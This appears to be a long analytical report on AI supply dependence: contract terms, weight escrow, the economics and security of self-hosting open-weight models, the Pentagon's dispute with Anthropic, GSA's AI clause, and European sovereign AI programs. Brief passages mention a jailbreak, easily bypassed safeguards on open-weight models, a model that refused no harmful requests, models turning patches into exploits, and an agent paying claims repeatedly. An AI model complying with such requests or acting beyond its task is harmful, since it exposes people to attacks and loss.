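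Data rules can still block the switch. National Law Review also advises buyers to demand approval rights over any other company that processes their data. If each of the 40 insurers had to approve OpenAI first, the software firm could wait weeks to use a substitute it had already tested. It should ask the insurers to approve the second provider when they sign.

### Putting model weights in escrow

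Customers of traditional software companies sometimes ask for escrow, in which the supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company. That company gives the code to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. An equivalent for AI would keep a copy of a model's weights where the provider could not withdraw it.

Besides the weights, the deposit would need the software that runs the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), the standard settings, and instructions for the hardware. If the service relies on separate safety classifiers, as Fable 5 did, the deposit would need those too. The provider would have to update the whole deposit with each new version, and someone would have to test that the copy worked.

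The contract would also have to specify what triggers a release. Bankruptcy is the easiest trigger to define. The customer might also want a release if the provider retires the model without an adequate replacement or suspends access for more than 30 days, but the provider could reasonably refuse to give up a valuable model over a temporary dispute.

Escrow would be least useful against a government order. Under June's directive, releasing Fable 5's weights to a company with foreign employees would probably have been a more serious violation than letting those employees use the model. A neutral company holding the weights in the United States would have to obey the same law as Anthropic, and moving them abroad beforehand could require a license.

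Even after a lawful release, few customers would have the servers and engineers to run a frontier model. A cloud company could run it for them, but would need the provider's permission and strong protection against theft. Providers have a strong commercial reason to refuse, because a leaked copy could help competitors and the provider could not take it back.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's standard terms include an escrow clause, and no leading provider appears to offer customers escrow for the weights of its frontier models. The closest alternatives leave the provider in control. Anthropic keeps the weights of its retired models, but wrote in an update on Claude Opus 3 that it was still working out when and how it could offer continued access to older models. OpenAI's dedicated capacity can keep a retired model available for longer, but OpenAI could still suspend it. A customer that needs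 a copy no provider can withdraw would do better to choose an open-weight model from the start.

### What buyers can get in practice

No contract clause can override a government order. If Anthropic had promised in writing never to suspend Fable 5, it would still have had to comply with the order in June. The promise could at most have entitled customers to compensation or an earlier exit.

Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology services and development agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that AI-specific terms were rare. The search doesn't show whether buyers asked for such terms and failed to get them, or never asked. Many of the agreements may have had little to do with hosted models, and private contracts could be different.

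Large customers have the best chance of negotiating, because a provider may accept unusual terms to win a multimillion-dollar commitment. A small company will probably have to accept the online terms, but it can still compare providers' notice periods before buying. It can also keep preview models out of important services, since OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer no assurance that preview models will remain available. Keeping its prepaid balance small also limits its risk, because OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or terminate a customer's credit balance along with its access, so a company that loses its account may also lose its prepaid money.

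## Running open-weight models on your own hardware

A company that has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need the provider to keep serving it, whereas no contract can keep a hosted model running against a government order. In early November 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its flagship model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Every copy already downloaded would still run if Moonshot deleted the weights from the site.

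### What a copy secures

A company that runs its own copy of a model decides when to retire it. The model never changes without warning, so prompts and test results stay valid. The company can also keep insurance claims or patient records on its own machines. It keeps any version it has fine-tuned, whereas OpenAI's customers lose theirs when OpenAI shuts down the underlying model.

A downloaded copy of a model doesn't improve, and Moonshot could decide not to release the weights of its next one. A business running its own copy has no outside provider that must fix faults or answer calls at night, so it needs engineers who can. It also needs GPUs, the chips that run AI models. If it rents them, it depends on a cloud company that could close its account, much as Anthropic closed Belo's.

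Self-hosting protects against government orders that bind only the provider, like the one in June. But a government can also order organizations in its own territory to stop using a model, as Washington did in February when it told federal agencies to drop Anthropic's. Digital Applied's *Do Not Single-Source Your AI* (2026), a consultancy's guide written during the June suspension, therefore goes too far in claiming that no outside party can switch off a self-hosted model by directive.

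### How much hardware a model needs

The weights take up most of the memory:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Parameters are the individual numbers in a model's weights. Developers often store each one in 16 bits, and users can compress them to 8 or 4 bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 500 GB. A server with eight 141 GB GPUs has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, so the model fits on one server and leaves 628 GB free.

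The table applies the formula to five models. Digital Applied lists the sizes of the first three. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the size of Amazon's Ergo, and Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the size of the last model.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Memory at 8 bits | Hardware needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Mini Code (Cohere) | 30 billion | 15 GB | 30 GB | 1 GPU |
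| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | 377 GB | 753 GB | 1 server |
| Kimi K2.7-Code (Moonshot) | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1,000 GB | 1 server |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 1,100 GB | 1 server |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 2,800 GB | 2 servers |

Real files are somewhat larger, because compressed weights come with extra numbers for converting them back.

The spare memory matters because the server also has to store a processed version of every request it is working on. Suppose this takes 100 KB per token (the true figure varies by model). A 10,000-token insurance claim would then need 1 GB, and a server running the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits could work on about 600 claims at once. At 8 bits, the model would still fit on one server but would leave only 128 GB, enough for about 120 claims.

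Many large open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. This saves computing time but not memory, since the next token may need different parameters.

One server is also a single point of failure. If one of its GPUs breaks, the model may stop, so a service that can't wait for a repair needs a spare.

### When self-hosting costs less than an API

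A provider's API charges by the token, while a server costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Self-hosting becomes cheaper above this volume:

break-even tokens per day = daily cost of the servers / API price per token

If an eight-GPU server rents for $25 an hour, the two servers needed to run Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $1,200 a day. Moonshot's own API charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

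The insurer processes 1,000 claims a day. If each claim has 10,000 tokens and its summary has 500, the API charges $20 for input and $5 for output, or $25 a day. That is an average of $2.38 per million tokens, so the break-even volume is $1,200 / $2.38, or about 504 million tokens a day. The insurer would need to process 48,000 claims a day to break even.

The break-even for self-hosting falls to 24,000 claims if the insurer would otherwise use Claude Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much as Kimi. But someone also has to run the servers. One engineer who costs $200,000 a year adds $548 a day, which raises the break-even against Kimi's API to about 70,000 claims.

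Idle hardware makes the difference. Suppose the two servers could process a billion tokens a day at full load, which the insurer would have to measure for its own work. The cost per token then depends on how busy they are:

| Share of capacity used | Hardware cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1.20 |
| 50% | $2.40 |
| 24% (fully busy for a 40-hour week, idle otherwise) | $5.00 |
| 1% (the insurer) | $114 |

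Self-hosting can therefore cost twice as much as Moonshot's API just because usage is concentrated in office hours. A provider avoids much of this problem by sharing its servers among many customers who are busy at different times.

Digital Applied calculates that in June, GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.7-Code, and suggests that this gap can pay for a backup. Both prices were for API access, so a company can get that saving by sending requests to the cheaper model, without running its own servers.

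A small model costs less to run because it can fit on one GPU, which costs $75 a day at the same rental rate. If a model the size of North Mini Code passed the insurer's test, running it all year would cost about $18,000 more than using Kimi's API, not counting staff.

### Stored copy, standby server or live deployment

A company that wants the weights only as a hedge can store a copy and rent servers when it needs them, keep servers on standby with the model installed, or use the model every day for part of its work.

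The cheapest of these is a stored copy. Storage for 1.4 TB costs little, and two short test runs a year on rented servers might bring the total to $10,000, including staff time. Recovery is slow because the company first has to find hardware, which may be scarce if a large withdrawal leaves many companies looking at once. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot itself stopped accepting new subscriptions in July, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

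Besides the weights, the copy has to include the license, the prompts, the test claims and the software that runs the model. Moonshot's instructions for starting Kimi K3.1 Pro refer to the model by its name on Hugging Face, so the software would normally try to download it from there. The company should try running the model from the copy with the internet connection off to see if anything is missing.

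A standby server restores service much faster. At 2 GB a second, 1.4 TB of weights loads in about 12 minutes, and an hour should be enough to load the model and check it. But two reserved servers cost $438,000 a year. A live deployment can take over within seconds because the gateway already sends it requests. It uses the same hardware as a standby and also replaces some API calls, so a company that has already paid for the servers might as well run live traffic on them. The deployment needs enough capacity for the full load.

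The service in the earlier example earned $200,000 a day, and each day it runs on a substitute saves $100,000. The figures below assume that a company with a stored copy takes seven days to get it running. They leave out the cost of engineers for the standby and live servers.

| Arrangement | Recovery time | Cost per year | Saved in a 19-day withdrawal | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
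| Stored copy | 7 days, if servers are available | $10,000 | $1.2 million | 0.8% |
| Standby servers | About 1 hour | $438,000 | $1.9 million | 23% |
| Live deployment | Seconds | $438,000, less the API fees it replaces | $1.9 million | 23% or less |

A company that can already fail over to a second provider should count only the events that would remove both providers. The earlier guess for two American providers was about a 2% chance a year. At that rate, it is worth keeping a stored copy of the model but not standby servers.

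Keeping standby servers is easier to justify when a service can't be down for a week or when data may not leave the company. The standby costs less if its servers otherwise do work that can be postponed in an emergency, such as overnight analysis. A company can also pay another provider to host the open-weight model, and keep its own stored copy in case that provider withdraws the model too.

### How far behind open-weight models are

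Raschka, who writes about how language models work, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, level with Claude Fable 5.

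Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that. The same happens with any model a company stores until the company replaces it, so the company should look for a better one once or twice a year.

Other estimates of general ability are similar. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. But benchmarks with public questions may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones.

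The gap in cybersecurity seems wider, though estimates vary. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. NIST placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

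An average gap of three months can be almost nothing on one task and very large on another. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary from the Korean PyTorch community, gives Moonshot's own results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal, Kimi scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. On ProgramBench, which tests rebuilding whole programs, Kimi scored 31.5 against 65.0 for a proprietary model. On HLE-Diamond, a test of expert knowledge, it scored 39.4 against 65.8 when neither model could use tools.

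Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second at launch on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Opus 5.5. But it ranked 13th overall, and first among open-weight models, in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real agent sessions, according to Wen Zhou (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

A model several months behind the best proprietary ones is good enough for many business tasks. If a proprietary model summarized claims well enough for an insurer in June, an open-weight model with similar general ability today will probably do so too, though the insurer still has to test it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will increasingly take over repetitive automation, including back-office work. Translating letters and sorting customer messages are tasks of this kind.

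Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) states that for tasks that take a person under eight hours, "either model does the job", whether open-weight or proprietary. But Mozilla's estimate uses the task length at which models succeed half the time, and an insurer that got half its summaries wrong would have to close the service. The finding is more useful for showing where proprietary models still have a clear lead, which is on tasks of roughly eight to 12 hours.

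The gap matters most for long programming projects and for security work, where a defender may face attackers with newer tools. Developers can also deliberately leave some abilities out of open releases. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights, and the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%.

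### China's proposed export controls

The strongest open-weight models come from China, so a company that relies on them for future upgrades depends partly on Chinese policy. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed in announcement No. 48 to add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The proposed entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

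The draft would cover a large model if it used more than 10^26 operations in training, had more than two trillion parameters or ranked among the world's ten most capable. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) attributes these thresholds to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. According to the account, China would also ban exports of models trained on its "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

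Xie and Huang (2026) reported the commerce ministry's explanation of the draft in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua. A Chinese company could keep selling access to a restricted model through an API, app or website without an export license, but it would need a license to install the model on a customer's servers abroad. The license would be automatic in lower-risk cases, such as installation on the company's own overseas cloud.

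The draft works against companies that want a hedge, because it regulates the transfer that would give them a copy of the model they could keep, but not the access that a provider can cut off at any time.

Approval would be easier to get for publishing weights openly than for transferring them privately. The ministry promised automatic licenses for open-source releases, with approval almost as soon as the developer files. The draft controls would exclude technology that developers have already made public, so they wouldn't apply to copies of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 that companies have already downloaded.

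Some of the rules already apply. Since October 16, Chinese exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology or license it for use abroad. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. A foreign takeover of the technology's Chinese owner also requires registration.

Observers disagreed about how this would affect open releases. On the day of the announcement, Saillofest (2026) asked in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* whether it was the end of large Chinese open-source models. On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian responded to such worries with a post announcing that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had completed registration and could release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment, and Stan could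 not verify the post.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence because, at 2.8 trillion parameters, it is well above the reported threshold, and Moonshot published its weights nearly three weeks after registration began. It isn't clear whether Moonshot had to register first, but the interim rules did not stop the release. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) also finds little sign that ordinary users will lose access.

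Later releases are at risk because the Chinese government could make licensing less automatic in a dispute with Washington. On October 29, EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) described the catalogue as a draft. The comment period ended on November 15, and as of early December the ministries do not seem to have published a final version, so the registration rule remains in force.

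A company that might want a Chinese model can protect itself cheaply by downloading it now. Planning on a better one arriving every few months is riskier.

### Licenses and foreign models

A company that has a model's weights can use them only as the license allows. Digital Applied lists GLM-5.2 under the MIT license and North Mini Code under Apache 2.0, two standard licenses that allow commercial use. Kimi K2.7-Code has a modified MIT license that requires attribution. Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own license, so a company that had approved K2.7-Code's terms would have to read the new ones.

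Lawyers should check whether the license allows the company to sell products built on the model, fine-tune the model and give customers the fine-tuned version. They should also save the license text with the weights, in case the developer offers later versions on different terms. Open weights rarely come with everything needed to reproduce the model. Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable releases it looked at included the training data information that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

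Neither the United States nor the European Union seems to have a general ban on private companies running Chinese open-weight models. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it." In Europe, Siemens uses Chinese models.

Some restrictions on Chinese AI services don't apply to downloaded copies of their models. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' personal data. A European company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data, though it still has to follow data protection law.

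Customers and sector regulators may be stricter than the law, especially with companies that sell to governments. A company whose customers refuse Chinese models can use Ergo instead, though by Raschka's measure it is about three months further behind.

### Safety work the provider used to do

Anthropic checks requests to Fable 5 with classifiers, stores them for 30 days to look for attacks, and can close abusive accounts. A company that runs its own model has to do this work itself. The Decoder reported AISI's finding that the safeguards of open-weight models are easy to get around because nobody controls access to the models.

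Some open-weight models rarely refuse harmful requests. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and biology that could have harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An insurer that uses a model only to summarize claims can set its software to reject any request that doesn't contain a claim. A company that gives thousands of employees an open chat window needs a separate classifier to screen requests and answers.

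An organization that hosts its own model also needs to keep logs, have someone read the alerts, and decide how long to keep the data. It isn't bound by a provider's retention rule, but it still has to deal with the problem the rule was meant to solve.

A company that hosts a capable model needs to control access to it, because an intruder could use it to attack others at the company's expense. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 exploited software flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. Moonshot's sample command for calling Kimi K3.1 Pro on a local server includes no password or key, which is fine for a first trial but dangerous on a shared network. Each application should have its own key, and only the gateway should be able to reach the server.

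The server should also have no general internet access. Moonshot's instructions for one common software library include turning on `trust_remote_code`, a setting that lets the computer run code supplied with the model. The company running the model should review that code, store the reviewed version and use only that version.

Security updates have become more urgent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a report of October 29 in which GLM 5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Much of the software for running open-weight models is also developed in public, so attackers may be able to study a fix while a company is still waiting for its monthly update. Someone should therefore review and install security fixes as soon as they appear, even if routine updates wait a few days.

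Updates to the server software don't fix the model. Anthropic responded to June's jailbreak with a new classifier for all its customers. A company that hosts its own model has to hear about a new jailbreak, test whether it works on its copy and change its filters. If nobody on staff can do that, the company would be safer paying a host that does.

Finally, the company needs a way to stop the model quickly. Suppose the insurer's agent starts paying the same claim repeatedly. Staff can block its key at the gateway to prevent new requests, but payments already in the queue may still go out, so they also have to revoke the agent's access to the payment system. They then stop the model on every server and save the logs.

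The insurer should name at least two people who can shut the model down without asking permission, and give them a list of every running copy, including fine-tuned versions and test servers. If a team has copied the weights to a machine that isn't on the list, that copy will keep running. The insurer can practice the shutdown when it rehearses the switch to a substitute.

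## Government procurement and sovereign AI programs

Governments buy AI models from the same few providers as companies, but unlike companies, they can set purchasing rules for a whole public sector, pay for national computing centers and fund models of their own. They can also be difficult customers, as Anthropic found when it refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

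US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed some uses that its commercial terms did not, including offensive hacking. But they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

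In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law does not address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth maintained that the military needed the models for every lawful purpose, and that a company should not be able to veto military operations through its terms of service.

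Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If the company refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

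Many civilian agencies cut access much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the General Services Administration (GSA) announced that it was suspending Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. On March 2, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it, which an up-to-date inventory would already have shown.

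### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The Pentagon's formal case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in one operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

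The technical evidence favored Anthropic. After supplying Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a contractor, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government produced no evidence to the contrary, and the district court noted in August that the government had backed away from claiming otherwise. In this respect, Claude Gov was closer to a self-hosted model than to Fable 5, which Anthropic could disable for everyone in June.

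But like any stored copy, a deployed version of Claude Gov did not improve. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., relied on this point when it ruled for the Pentagon. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the military can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon tests each version before using it, so it could have rejected one that refused military tasks, but it would then have had to keep an aging model or find another supplier. The Pentagon therefore did depend on Anthropic, but a lack of acceptable new versions would have affected it much more slowly than the sudden shutdown Michael described.

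### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers manipulation by "any person."

| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
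| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Effect | Bars agencies from enforcing the February orders | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had just threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. Agencies later sought to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

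In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude so it would not perform some national security work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

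Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deceptive acts and that openly enforcing a contract restriction is not deceptive. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being designated a security threat.

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move. The Pentagon also had a sound reason to leave a provider whose terms it could not accept. It is harder to explain why it needed a security designation to do so. The majority's explanation was that contractors had built Claude into their own products, and that examining each use would have been slow and uncertain. A complete break avoided that work, but Anthropic estimated that the February orders could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

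Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law remains in force unless the court rehears the case.

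### Seven months to replace one model

The Pentagon already had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it did not need to find new suppliers. In June it was testing all three companies' models on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September it planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

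The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to the Korean outlet iNews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). The report came 220 days after Trump's order and more than a month after the deadline. The headline of Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) called the delay unexplained, but iNews24 attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude.

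Seven months is well short of the 12 to 18 months that Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security had expected certifying a replacement to take. However, removing Claude doesn't show that the new systems can do everything it did, and the Pentagon has not published a comparison of the old and new systems.

The Pentagon could also keep using Claude during the move, an advantage few customers get. If Anthropic had withdrawn the model on February 27, the Pentagon would have faced months of disruption despite its other contracts.

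Using several providers also gave the Pentagon little more choice of terms, because Hegseth had ordered in January that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. A supplier that later objects to a military use could therefore end up in a dispute like Anthropic's.

### GSA's new AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government use. While the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute, GSA wrote a standard clause for buying AI. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not have refused a request on the basis of the provider's own policies, though the provider would not have had to retrain its model.

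This came close to promising that the provider would never suspend the customer. The draft made whoever signed the contract responsible for the developer's compliance, so if a reseller sold Claude to an agency and Anthropic then enforced its usage policy, the reseller would have broken its contract with the government even though Anthropic made the decision.

The June draft pulled back from the license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also capped what contractors would owe for removing a system, and required the government to give notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for cause. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected, partly because the clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

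GSA then issued the clause as a "class deviation," which lets agencies use it before a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it overrides conflicting terms of service and covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is an important feature. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts on November 6.

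*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed performance problems. If the government ends an order for cause, the contractor's liability for removing the system is capped at 25% of the order's value. Contractors have seven days to report a change that makes a model markedly less safe, accurate or truthful.

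These terms make it easier for an agency to leave a provider, but they do much less to keep a model available. Two provisions in the first draft would help with a withdrawal. Providers would have had to let agencies export their data, including conversation histories, in open formats. They would also have had to make a reasonable effort to keep an old model running alongside a major new one for 30 days before retiring it. That is enough time to run a test like the insurer's, but not to rebuild systems like the Pentagon's.

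The clause may also make self-hosting harder for contractors. GSA doesn't require its foreign-control rules to be passed down the supply chain for some open-source software and for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Most leading open models don't qualify for this exemption because their developers publish only the weights. Nvidia had argued that the obligations should depend on who handles government data, not on who made the model.

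### Four ways to depend on another country

Washington can write a contract with an American provider and enforce it in an American court. A ministry in Berlin or Paris faces a different problem, since a foreign government can order its provider to stop. Sovereign AI programs try to reduce that exposure, but the word "sovereign" can refer to any of four separate dependencies:

- **Chips.** Nearly all large AI systems outside China run on chips that American companies design. A government that restricts exports can stop new deliveries, but installed chips keep working, so the damage builds up over years as they age and demand grows.
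- **Data centers.** A country without enough computing has to send requests abroad or rent space from foreign companies.
- **Model weights.** A country whose organizations hold no copy of a model loses it when the provider stops serving it.
- **Legal control of the operator.** An American company must obey US orders even in a data center in Frankfurt. A European data center therefore doesn't protect a customer if an American company runs it.

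The June suspension affected European customers even though they had electricity, chips and data centers, because Anthropic held the model weights and had to follow the order.

Chip restrictions have also affected Europe. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put western European countries in a favored group for chip purchases and much of eastern Europe in a more restricted one. Switzerland was in the restricted group too. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying.

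### What the EU is paying for

The EU has put most of its effort into computing. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 "AI factories", centers that give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers. One is built around JUPITER, a machine in Jülich, Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. JUPITER opened in September 2025 and cost about €500 million, shared between the EU and Germany.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories," each with about 100,000 advanced chips and large enough to train leading models. None seems to be running yet. AI Frontiers reported in June 2026 that the EU had scaled the plans down and repeatedly delayed its Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to speed up data center construction.

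In October 2025 the Commission also opened a tender, worth up to €180 million over six years, to buy cloud services for EU institutions. The tender scores bidders on eight aspects of sovereignty, including which country's law they fall under and where their components come from. This should work better than a requirement to "buy European," because a European company that resells an American service would score poorly on legal control. But it applies only to what EU institutions buy, which is a small part of the market.

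### Britain and Switzerland

Britain's largest public AI computer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. It has been fully operational since July 2025 and is used mainly for research. The government also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that supports British AI companies. A British lab can use Isambard-AI to train or run its own models, but a hospital or tax office that lost access to Claude would still need someone to choose another model, test it and provide a reliable service around it.

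In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model with 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Anyone can download the weights under a license that allows commercial use. At 8 bits per parameter, the larger version takes up 70 GB, so a ministry could run it on one large GPU. The developers also published the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so Apertus might qualify as "fully open" under the U.S. General Services Administration's definition.

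Apertus is far smaller than the leading models and performed well below them when it came out. It is mainly useful as a hedge for tasks that a modest model can already do, such as translation and document sorting. JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Alps all use Nvidia's GH200 chip, so none of these programs removes the dependence on American chips.

| Program or arrangement | Chips | Data centers | Model weights | Legal control of the operator |
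|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER and other EU AI factories | Remains | Removed | Remains, unless users run an open-weight model | Removed |
| Planned EU gigafactories | Remains | Removed, if built | Remains, unless Europeans train or run open models there | Depends on who runs them |
| Isambard-AI (Britain) | Remains | Removed | Remains, unless users run an open-weight model | Removed |
| Apertus on Alps (Switzerland) | Remains | Removed | Removed | Removed |
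| American model served from Europe by a US company | Remains | Partly removed | Remains | Remains |
| Promise of access from the US government | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

"Removed" means only that a foreign government could not cut off what the program provides, not that the program has enough capacity for the whole country or that its models are good enough.

### Europe's response to the June suspension

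The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, published *Dependence Day?* (2026) on June 15, three days after the order. The council argued that a foreign "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. It called for more public and private demand for European AI, enough computing power to develop European models, recruitment of engineers from abroad, and European research on frontier models. It also worried that governments would use warnings about existential risk to justify locking down the best models and restricting open-source AI.

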